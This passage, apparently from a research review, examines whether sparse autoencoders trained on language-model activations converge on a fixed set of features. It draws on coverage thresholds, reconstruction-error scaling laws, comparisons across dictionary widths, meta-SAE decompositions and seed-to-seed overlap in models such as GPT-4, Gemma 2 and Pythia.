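Coffee shops are a better case, because the facts about a shop are largely arbitrary. You can't infer when a particular shop opened from the words "coffee shop" and the name of a neighbourhood. The model must store such a fact somewhere, but it could do so in weights that respond to the words of the shop's name, without giving the shop a separate direction in the middle layer. Whether the shop then counts as a feature depends on whether later layers respond to it as a unit.

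Researchers could train a simple classifier to recognise each borough that lacks a dedicated latent, first from the original activations and then from the dictionary's reconstruction. If it worked equally well on both, the dictionary would have captured the borough through a combination of latents. If it worked only on the original activations, the missing information would be in the residual. Without such a test, we know only that 40% of the boroughs lack a dedicated latent, not that they have undiscovered features.

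### Whether the threshold belongs to the dictionary or the network

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to the model's own training data, so concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other. The model may never form features for concepts that rarely appear in its training data, in which case a wider dictionary would not find them. Or it may form those features, but the SAE gets too few examples to learn them. The researchers could not tell which explanation accounts for the threshold.

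Changing the SAE's training text but not the network can separate the two. In a September 2024 note from Anthropic, Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported that even the 34-million-latent dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons. After they added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, the latents most useful for recognising harmful prompts became more specific to that topic. The evidence is weak, because the latents listed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* already included several on engineered viruses. The added text may have changed which latents were most useful without uncovering many new features.

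Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They wanted to reach rare concepts without training dictionaries of a billion latents. They started with a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2b, a small language model, and trained one version further on general web text and another on 13.9 million tokens selected from the same web text for their relevance to physics. On physics articles, both versions had about 100 latents active per token.

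Muhamed and colleagues then listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly pushes the model to produce next. They grouped the tokens in the physics articles by frequency and checked what share of each group appeared on at least one latent's list. The physics version covered a significantly larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. This is a looser test than whether a concept has its own latent, because it only measures which words the latents promote. Still, both versions used the same network and width, so the difference must come from the dictionary's training text.

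The threshold is therefore at least partly a property of the dictionary. This supports the dark matter argument, since it suggests that the network represents some things that a general dictionary of the same width misses. But researchers cannot use the threshold rule to count the network's features, because the threshold for a topic shifts with the text they choose to train the dictionary on. One reader of the LessWrong post gave an extreme case, a dictionary trained only on chess data whose latents were all about chess. In reply, the post's author suggested training SAEs on English and Arabic text in various proportions until a latent for Arabic appeared. That experiment would show how common a feature has to be in the dictionary's training data to get its own latent, regardless of how common it is in the model's training data.

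The post's author also doubted that wider dictionaries simply reach rarer concepts, since they should then keep the concepts that narrower dictionaries found. By the author's count, only 7 of 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic listed for the smallest dictionary had a counterpart among those listed for the largest. However, a commenter pointed out that the lists were probably not exhaustive, so a latent could be in the dictionary but missing from the list.

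### Later studies

No published study appears to have repeated the test with the four families of concepts, on Claude or any other model, so it is unknown whether the threshold keeps falling in proportion to the number of alive latents beyond 12 million.

The closest later test uses photographs of birds that people have annotated with attributes such as colour. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches these attributes to latents in dictionaries for image models. For purple underparts, a rare attribute, the method retrieved four images, and none showed it. This fits the idea that rare concepts tend to lack a latent, but it is a single example. Groups of latents also matched the attributes better than single latents, which is another reason to doubt that one concept should correspond to one latent.

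The same work shows that match scores rise with dictionary width even when the activations are random, because a larger pool of latents is more likely to contain a chance match. This can inflate coverage estimates for wider dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues partly avoided the problem by examining only five latents per concept at every width and having a person judge the explanations.

Researchers outside the large AI companies could now repeat the original test on public dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

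## Measurement: how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries widen

Checking for London boroughs or chemical elements only finds gaps that someone thought to look for. Reconstruction error covers everything a dictionary leaves out, including features nobody has named. Researchers can train dictionaries of several widths on the same layer, measure the error of each and fit a curve to the results. Such a curve is a scaling law, and it usually has the form

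$$E(n) = A\,n^{-b} + c$$

Here $n$ is the width and $E$ is the share of the variance in the activations that the dictionary fails to explain. The width exponent $b$ sets how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows, and $c$ is a constant that remains however wide it gets. (The width exponent describes reconstruction error, not feature frequencies, so it differs from the tail exponent α.)

If a layer has a fixed number of features, each with its own direction, the error should level off sharply near the width at which the dictionary can hold them all. If rarer features keep appearing as the dictionary widens, the error should keep falling along a smooth power law. A fitted curve with a constant term $c$ approaches $c$ gradually and has no particular width at which it flattens, so the constant does not represent a sharp levelling-off.

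In April 2024, Anthropic reported that training loss fell consistently as its researchers widened dictionaries to several million latents. They cautioned that loss is an imperfect guide to how useful the latents are, and that the relationship might not hold at large scale.

### The fits for GPT-4 and Gemma

OpenAI researchers fitted the best-known law to GPT-4 activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes. Their SAEs keep only the $k$ largest latent activations on each token, so dictionaries of different widths can have exactly the same sparsity. The researchers trained the dictionaries until the error stopped improving, then fitted one law to width and sparsity together:

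$$E(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The width exponent is therefore $0.017 + 0.042\ln k$, which is 0.16 with 32 active latents and 0.22 with 128. Doubling the width cuts the first term by 11% and 14%, respectively. The second term does not depend on width.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the simpler form to public dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. With about 60 latents active, they obtained

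$$E(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

The table gives the share of variance that each law leaves unexplained.

| Width | GPT-4, 32 active | GPT-4, 128 active | Gemma 2 9B, about 60 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Constant | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

If the Gemma fit holds, a dictionary with a billion latents would explain only three percentage points more of the variance than one with a million. Neither law has a break that would suggest the dictionary had no more features left to find.

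The bottom rows extrapolate a long way, because the joint GPT-4 law was fitted to dictionaries with well under a million latents. The OpenAI researchers also trained a dictionary with 16 million latents, but they ran short of compute before it converged. Only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with 65% in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, so dead latents were not the main problem.

Training data may be a bigger obstacle. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the dictionary's width. A dictionary 256 times as wide would therefore need about 37 times as many tokens, and its average latent would fire on only a seventh as many training tokens. The researchers note that this trend must eventually break, because the number of examples per latent would otherwise approach zero.

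The unexplained variance affects how well the model predicts text. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more lenient measure, which uses the damage from setting the activations to zero as its baseline.

Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error at a fixed sparsity, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened. This would fit with larger models having more features, but it could also happen because their activation vectors have more dimensions to reconstruct.

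### Whether the constant is real

The OpenAI researchers kept a constant term in their fits because it made them substantially better over the widths they could train, though they did not expect the true curve to have one. A wide enough dictionary can rebuild any activation vector almost perfectly, even with one latent active at a time, by having a latent close to every possible direction. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the network, but because it is possible, the true error curve must eventually drop below any positive constant.

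"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" suggests that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured part might resemble random noise. It reports a control in which SAEs were trained on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with 32 latents active. The width exponent, which measures how quickly error falls as latents are added, was 0.04 on the noise, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 Small activations of similar dimension. Halving the error would therefore take about 34 million times as many latents on the noise, compared with 14 times as many on the GPT-2 Small activations.

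Making the dictionary a thousand times wider would shrink a noise-like component by only 24%, so the component could be mistaken for a constant. The control shows that noise could produce the bend in the curve, but not that GPT-4's activations contain such noise.

The size of the constant is also uncertain. When the OpenAI researchers fitted the GPT-4 error against training compute instead of width, they got 0.09, about half the values in the table. A difference in sparsity can't explain the gap, because the joint law still gives a constant of 0.16 with 512 latents active.

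A fit without a constant can also look very similar over the available widths. The Gemma curve gives 31% unexplained variance at 16,384 latents and 22% at one million, and a plain power law through those two points stays within about one percentage point of the curve between them. At a billion latents, however, the plain power law predicts 12% unexplained variance, while the Gemma curve predicts 19%.

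*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of newer fits, and it has the same difficulty. It analysed 844 public dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but most layers had dictionaries of only two widths, too few to estimate a constant. At three layers of the 2B model that had more widths, the width exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 with a constant in the formula, and between 0.12 and 0.23 without one.

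Six layers had enough widths for the comparison. At five of them, the form with a constant scored better than three alternatives on a measure that penalises extra parameters. But the researchers first removed 19 of 212 data points that no such curve could fit well, for example because the error rose as the dictionary widened. Most of the removed points came from dictionaries of about 524,000 and one million latents, which had received the least training relative to their width. These widths would also give the best evidence on whether the curve levels off.

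### Curved surfaces and differences between layers

Zaher and colleagues found that the width exponent varied considerably from layer to layer. In fits without a constant term, it was low in the middle and final layers of both models and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, where it was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value for the same depth and sparsity. A law fitted at one layer therefore can't describe a whole network.

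The researchers explain the variation by the shape of the region that the activations occupy. If the activations lie on a curved surface, a few straight directions can match it closely only over a small area. To test this, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, varying dimension and curvature independently. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell with width. Curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width, 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed exactly flat surfaces with almost no error.

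The constant may therefore come from curvature as well as from noise. Curvature can make improvement extremely slow, but it does not impose a permanent minimum, because with unlimited latents, one can sit close to every possible direction, as the OpenAI researchers point out. On the circle of weekdays, for example, the error keeps shrinking as directions are added, even with one latent active. Zaher and colleagues argue instead that when few latents may be active, curvature leaves some error even with unlimited latents, though they leave open whether the error they measured would persist at infinite width.

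### What the residual consists of

Olah used the phrase "dark matter" for features too rare to find, but Engels and colleagues use it for all the variance an SAE leaves unexplained. They assume this variance has three sources. Some comes from features the dictionary has not yet learned. Some comes from dense structure, meaning anything in the activations that is not a sum of a few directions, such as noise. The SAE itself adds the rest, for instance when interference makes a latent fire too weakly.

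To separate these parts, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the residual from the original activation vector. Features without a latent still have directions in that vector, so a linear map should predict much of their contribution. It should be worse at predicting the SAE's own mistakes, which arise from a nonlinear encoder. The researchers fitted the map on 150,000 activation vectors and tested it on another 97,000.

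The map predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the dictionary. A similar test predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the residual's squared length. The map predicted a smaller share of the residual in wider dictionaries, as one would expect if those dictionaries had learned some of the missing features.

In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the part of the error that the map could not predict stayed at roughly the same share of the total variance as width grew at a fixed sparsity. At other layers, it seemed to fall somewhat. Engels and colleagues assumed that the flat trend would continue and attributed most of the unpredictable part to the SAE. They attributed the declining part of the error curve to unlearned features and the rest to dense structure.

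In the Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,384 latents, the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error were about equal. Together with the fitted curve, this implies that the 31% of variance left unexplained consists of roughly 16 percentage points of SAE error, 12 points of unlearned features and 3 points of dense structure. With a million latents, unlearned features would account for only about 3 of the 22 unexplained points.

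That division depends on how well the linear map separates the parts. Engels and colleagues tested this on artificial data where they knew the true amount of each part. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations, left out some of the latents, and added noise to imitate dense structure and SAE error. The estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for SAE error.

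A second test, on sums of random directions, failed. It used 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once. Without noise, the unpredictable part should have stayed at zero, but it changed with the number of directions left out. Engels and colleagues consider random directions a poor imitation of real activations. The failure still matters here because a linear map cannot perfectly read so many overlapping features, so some of what looks like SAE error could be unlearned features in superposition. They acknowledge that their method gives only an upper bound on the SAE's own contribution.

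Training new SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts modestly supported treating them as different. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. However, the unpredictable part barely shrank when the researchers kept the same dictionary but used a slower, more accurate method to choose which latents fire. If the original SAE causes the unpredictable part, the cause must be mostly the dictionary's directions, not the encoder's errors in selecting latents.

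Specialised dictionaries offer another check on how much of the predictable part consists of unlearned features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller residual, and a linear map could predict less of it. This suggests the general dictionaries lacked medical features that a dictionary could learn, in line with the earlier result for physics.

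### Why variance does not translate into a count

A feature contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to its frequency times the square of its strength, so very rare features hardly affect the error. Suppose a typical token has 60 features of equal strength. A million more features, each present on one token in a billion, would together add 0.001 features per token, or about 0.002% of the variance. That change is too small to detect with any fit in the table. The error curve could therefore look flat while most of the network's features remained undiscovered.

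Error can also fall even if a wider dictionary captures no new features. The OpenAI researchers note that comparing error across widths is not quite fair, because a wider dictionary can convey more information with the same number of active latents. Choosing 32 latents from 16,384 takes about 330 bits, while choosing 32 from 16.8 million takes about 650. Even a dictionary with poor directions can benefit from the extra choice. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

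The gains from widening a dictionary may also matter less to the network's output than to reconstruction. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared seven dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the widest with 64 times as many latents as the narrowest. Across this range, the paper's measure of how much the dictionary represents grew 15.6-fold, while its measure of how much of it influences the output grew only 4.35-fold.

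A power law in feature frequencies can produce a power law in the error, but so can a single feature manifold. Suppose an SAE uses one latent at a time to approximate points on a surface with $d$ dimensions. Halving the distance between neighbouring latents takes $2^d$ times as many latents and cuts the squared error to about a quarter, so the error falls as $n^{-2/d}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. For a ten-dimensional surface the width exponent is 0.2, which lies between the two GPT-4 values of 0.16 and 0.22. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that manifolds can in some conditions lead an SAE to learn far fewer features than it has latents. A smooth fall in error could therefore come from a long tail of new features or from ever finer divisions of a few old ones.

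## Comparison across widths: what the additional latents of a wider dictionary represent

Reconstruction error cannot show whether a wider dictionary's additional latents represent new features or finer divisions of old ones, so researchers also compare the latents of two dictionaries of different widths for the same layer. They check which latents in the wider dictionary have a counterpart in the narrower one.

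### Splitting and new concepts

When Bricken and colleagues widened the dictionaries for their one-layer model, several more specific latents often replaced a single one. They called this feature splitting. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, a code that writes binary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters in base64 and another mainly on digits. The researchers worked out what the third responded to only after decoding the passages that activated it most strongly. The decoded passages contained plain text, unlike the top passages for the other two latents.

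These splits match differences in what the model predicts. After a single digit in base64, the model assigns a lower probability to another digit, because two digits in a row would normally form one token. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing promotes next words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a wider dictionary has a latent for "the" in machine learning texts that promotes "dataset" and "classifier". One of the wider dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that two quantities, the token and the context, might be enough to describe such a family, in which case the hundred latents could come from far fewer features.

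In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco latent became two and then eleven as the dictionaries widened, roughly in proportion to the number of alive latents. If every latent had split at this rate, hardly any would have been left for new concepts. But Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake latents in the two wider dictionaries that had no counterpart in the narrowest, where even the closest latents seemed unrelated to earthquakes. Each case is a single example from one small region of the dictionaries, so the two don't show which kind of growth is more common.

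### Why training favours splitting

A dictionary can split its latents even if the network has a hierarchy of general and specific features. Suppose a dictionary had one latent for all base64 and another for base64 that encodes plain text. Both would fire on encoded text, and the sparsity penalty would count both activations. The penalty is lower if encoded text activates only its own latent and the other latent covers the rest of base64. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) generalizes this reasoning to show that in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another latent is also active.

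In Dorrell's theory, an extremely wide dictionary keeps refining its categories until each ray of the data (all activation vectors that point in the same direction) has its own latent. Two real activation vectors almost never point in exactly the same direction, so this limit is close to one latent per data point. The theory describes ideal dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty, and it leaves out the limits of real encoders and designs that fix the number of active latents.

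For dictionaries of this kind, there is no reason to expect the number of latents in use to level off at the number of features. It is better to track how many latents add information that the narrower dictionary lacked.

### Stitching latents into a narrower dictionary

Leask and colleagues measured this with a method they call SAE stitching. They applied it to their eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, whose widths double at each step from 768 to 98,304, and to two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

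1. Take a latent from the wider dictionary and compute the cosine similarity (the overlap from the section on theory) between its direction and every direction in the narrower dictionary. Keep the highest value.
2. Insert the latent into the narrower dictionary. It keeps its own encoder, so it fires on the same tokens as before, and its contribution joins the reconstruction.
3. Check whether the average squared error falls or rises.
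4. Repeat this for the other latents, then choose a similarity threshold that roughly separates the latents that lower the error from those that raise it.

Latents below the threshold are "novel latents" and those above it are "reconstruction latents". The threshold is 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma.

Suppose the activation vector is (2, 1) and the narrower dictionary reconstructs it as (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent that contributes (0, 1) removes the error, but adding one that contributes (2, 0) raises it to 5, because the reconstruction already includes that part and becomes (4, 0).

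A reconstruction latent therefore has to replace its counterparts instead of being added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked all pairs of latents above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole. They added the novel latents first and then made the swaps, which let them move gradually from the 768-latent dictionary to the 12,288-latent one. Adding novel latents raised L0, and the swaps mostly lowered it.

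One novel latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower, 768-latent dictionary has a similarity of only 0.35 and responds to words like "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent is active, reconstruction error rises in both dictionaries, but it rises twice as much in the narrower one.

The first doubling, from 768 to 1,536 latents, gave these results when the researchers inserted the wider dictionary's latents one at a time:

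| Highest similarity to a latent in the narrower dictionary | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

The threshold classifies 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) as novel, while 909 (59%) reduce the error when added to the narrower dictionary. The two criteria disagree on a fifth of the latents, nearly all of which are classified as reconstruction latents but still reduce the error. Chance differences between training runs probably explain little of the 43%, since 94% of latents have a match above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same width.

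Inserting all 657 novel latents together reduced the error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent dictionary has 18% lower error than the 768-latent one, so the novel latents alone accounted for about half of the improvement.

The 43% is a share of all latents in the wider dictionary, and the share among the additional latents is higher. If each of the original 768 latents still has a counterpart, those counterparts make up 768 of the 879 reconstruction latents. That leaves only 111 additional latents that divide up what the original latents already represented, while the other 657 are novel.

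### How the novel share changes with width

A later paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), cites a lower figure, crediting Leask and colleagues with finding that only a third of the latents are novel after a doubling. The text of Leask and colleagues' paper does not state this figure, and its only count is the 657 latents of the first doubling. The figure probably comes from *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a 2024 post by Bussmann and Leask that introduced the method. The post puts the novel share at about 35% without saying which widths this refers to, and its detailed count is again 657 of 1,536. Even if a third is right, about two thirds of the additional latents would be novel, by the same reasoning as before.

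Another experiment in the post gives a better idea of the trend. Bussmann and Leask started a pool with the dictionary of 768 latents, then went through the wider dictionaries in order, adding only the latents whose similarity to everything already in the pool was below 0.7. They reported the size of the pool at several points, so the share of novel latents can be calculated.

| Dictionaries used so far | Latents in the pool | Added since the previous row | Share of the latents examined |
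|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 768 | – | – |
| Up to 1,536 | 1,425 | 657 of 1,536 | 43% |
| Up to 12,288 | 10,485 | 9,060 of 21,504 | 42% |
| Up to 49,152 | 40,214 | 29,729 of 73,728 | 40% |

Between the second row and the last, the share barely changed, while the widest dictionary grew 32-fold and the pool grew 28-fold. If the layer had, say, 10,000 features and the method counted only features, the share should have fallen sharply in the last row.

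The pool is weaker evidence against convergence than its size suggests, because its 40,214 latents are not all separate features. It leaves out every reconstruction latent, so a latent from a wide dictionary can count as novel even if it closely resembles one that Bussmann and Leask had passed over earlier. The novel latents also overlap with one another. When the pool drew on too many widths, reconstruction worsened because several latents supplied parts of the same direction, and the researchers had to retrain the decoder. With 10,485 latents, the pool had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Part of the increase probably comes from general and specific latents that fire on the same content.

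The similarity criterion also sets no practical limit on how many latents can count as novel. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions at this point in the network, and the formula from the section on theory guarantees space for more than 10⁴⁰ directions whose overlaps all stay below 0.7. Even a latent with a random, meaningless direction would almost certainly count as novel. Inserting latents one by one guards against this, because a useless latent should not lower the error, but the published counts from that test cover only the first doubling.

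### Taking a dictionary's own directions apart

Some reconstruction latents in the wider GPT-2 dictionaries closely matched several latents in the narrower one, so splitting alone does not explain how these latents change. Bricken and colleagues had also noticed that latents both split and merge when a dictionary widens.

Leask and colleagues suspected that many of these were composed latents, which combine simpler ones. In Smith's example, nine latents, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, can replace six separate latents for the colours and shapes without adding anything new.

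To look for composed latents, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It reconstructed each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

Many of the decompositions make sense to a person. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The researchers gave a language model the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong candidates were random, though, so "scientists" alone might often be enough to pick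 out Einstein.

The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary narrow dictionary. Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar width and retrained the encoder, and the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. Much of what the dictionary of 49,152 latents represents therefore seems to be combinations of directions that a far narrower dictionary also contains.

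There are about 1.2 trillion ways to choose four meta-latents from 2,304. So even if a layer had only a few thousand basic features, the number of latents might not converge, because a dictionary could keep adding latents that combine those features at any width anyone could train.

It is less clear how much of the dictionary really consists of combined features. The 55% is far above chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in 768 dimensions. But the directions might compress well partly because activations use some dimensions much more than others, and not because each latent combines several features. "Scientist", "famous" and "German" also fit Max Planck as well as Einstein, so the unexplained 45% may contain whatever distinguishes the two in the network. The Einstein latent would then include something new along with its familiar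 parts.

If composition comes from the way SAEs are trained, a different training method should reduce it. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained a meta-SAE alongside an ordinary one for GPT-2 Large and penalised the main dictionary whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its directions. A measure of how much latents fire together fell by 7.5%, and interpretability scores rose by 7.6%. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. Bussmann and colleagues also found less composition in Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries together. The training objective therefore causes at least some of the composed latents, but Levinson's modest gains don't show how many.

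### Latents that are both novel and composed

Stitching and meta-SAEs can classify the same latent in opposite ways. If a latent's direction is the sum of several equally strong parts at right angles, its similarity to each part is 1 divided by the square root of the number of parts. A blue square has two parts, so the similarity is 0.71, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent in GPT-2. With three parts the similarity is 0.58, and with four, the average number of meta-latents per direction, it is 0.5. Stitching would therefore classify a four-part latent as novel even if the narrower dictionary already had all four parts.

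The insertion test should detect such cases, because adding a latent made entirely of old parts would count those parts twice and raise the error. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error at the first doubling, so pure recombinations were probably rare there. However, the meta-SAE results come from a dictionary 32 times as wide. The share of novel latents could therefore stay near 40% as dictionaries grow, while more of those latents recombine old parts instead of adding new information. Researchers could check this by running the insertion test at every doubling and reporting how many novel latents still lower the error.

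The novel share is also uncertain because it depends on the similarity threshold, and Bussmann and Leask called 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. The similarities cluster at the high end and trail off gradually, with no gap between novel and reconstruction latents to set the threshold by. A latent at 0.7 has about half its squared length along its closest match and half at right angles to it. At 0.4, the threshold for Gemma, 84% is at right angles. A reconstruction latent in Gemma could therefore point mostly in a new direction, so the novel shares of the two models are not comparable.

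Similar directions do not guarantee similar behaviour either. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or directions at right angles and always fire together, even in dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, if a latent splits into eleven equal parts that keep its direction but fire on separate sets of tokens, each part has a similarity of 1 to the original by direction but only 0.30 by activation.

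The gap may be smaller in practice. For the two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found that the two kinds of similarity agreed well when the directions had a similarity above 0.5, with one accounting for 87% of the variance in the other. This is reassuring for pairs near the 0.7 threshold, but less so for Gemma, where the threshold is below 0.5.

Neither kind of similarity shows whether the network uses a latent as a unit. Suvorikova and colleagues treat causal similarity as a separate measure. Two latents are causally similar if removing each one's contribution changes the model's output in similar ways. Later layers can respond identically to two directions at right angles, so two latents that stitching treats as different might have the same effect on the model's output. The insertion test cannot detect this because it measures only reconstruction.

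Leask and colleagues tested whether wider dictionaries were more useful for recognising known properties, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. They trained classifiers that each used only one latent. Across eight datasets, accuracy did not rise consistently with width. Wider dictionaries may therefore add some information about properties that these datasets do not cover, or split the relevant property among several latents.

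A fairly direct causal test could show whether a composed latent represents anything beyond its meta-latents. A researcher could replace the Einstein latent's contribution with the sum of its meta-latents and ask the model for facts that are true only of Einstein. If the model still answered correctly, the separate latent would probably be just a convenient way to represent that combination. If it answered incorrectly, and adding back the unexplained part of the latent's direction restored the correct answers, the wider dictionary would represent something that the narrower one did not.

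## Repetition: training the same dictionary with different seeds

When a wider dictionary contains a latent that a narrower one lacks, the cause may be the extra width or chance in training. Researchers can isolate the effect of chance by training a dictionary again at the same width with a different seed.

Training the same dictionary with different seeds also tests whether a layer has a fixed number of features. Suppose it has $M$ features and each run learns $n$ of them, with every feature equally likely to be learned. Two runs then share a fraction $n/M$ of their latents. That fraction should rise towards 100% as the dictionary widens and $n$ approaches $M$, and the combined list of features from many runs should stop growing once it contains all $M$.

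### Matching the latents of two runs

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 17 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) paired latents across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing the most similar latents first can give a lower total. Suppose latent A in one run has a similarity of 0.9 to latent C in the other run and 0.8 to latent D, while latent B has a similarity of 0.85 to C and 0.3 to D. Pairing A with C first leaves B with D, for a total of 1.2. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.65.

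Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The dictionaries were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed. The researchers paired latents across the two dictionaries, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, the dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents.

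If every feature were equally likely to be learned, an overlap of 42% between two runs would imply about 78,000 features in total. Results from seven more runs contradicted this assumption. With a 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1.3% of a run's latents should have had no counterpart in the other eight, but about 35% had none. The nine dictionaries therefore contain roughly 103,000 latents that appear in only one run, which is already more than the estimated total of 78,000.

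The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A power law with an offset, a constant that the share never falls below, fitted the decline significantly better than one without. If the offset is real, each new run would add latents that no earlier run had. But the fit covers only two to nine runs, so it can't show what would happen after hundreds.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. An earlier post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported a 53% overlap for dictionaries of the same width on the same layer.

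### Width, architecture and the number of active latents

Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose (2025) widened their dictionaries. For a layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". If wider dictionaries were finding more of a fixed set of features, the overlap should have risen.

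Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement between dictionaries of the same width, which seems to contradict this, but Shi and colleagues note that the figure comes from two dictionaries of only 3,072 latents. Those were also ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK dictionaries, which fix the number of active latents per token. Leask and colleagues also used a different criterion for agreement, comparing only decoder directions.

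In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the architectures at a single width. For each latent, they measured the reappearance rate, which is the share of other runs that contain a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if this rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. At 16,384 latents on a layer of GPT-2, a ReLU dictionary with about 62 latents active per token had 81% stable and 0.3% unstable latents, while a TopK dictionary with 64 active had 52% stable and 10% unstable. But the ReLU dictionary explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

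Architecture therefore explains part of the gap between 94% and 42%. The effect of width is less consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of several widths for nine layers. The table shows four of those layers, with the shares of stable latents converted into counts.

| Layer | Unstable share, width 16,384 | Unstable share, width 65,536 | Stable latents, width 16,384 | Stable latents, width 65,536 |
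|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 22% | 9% | 5,600 | 25,400 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8% | 5% | 7,300 | 28,300 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6% | 47% | 8,400 | 20,700 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2% | 11,200 | 33,400 |

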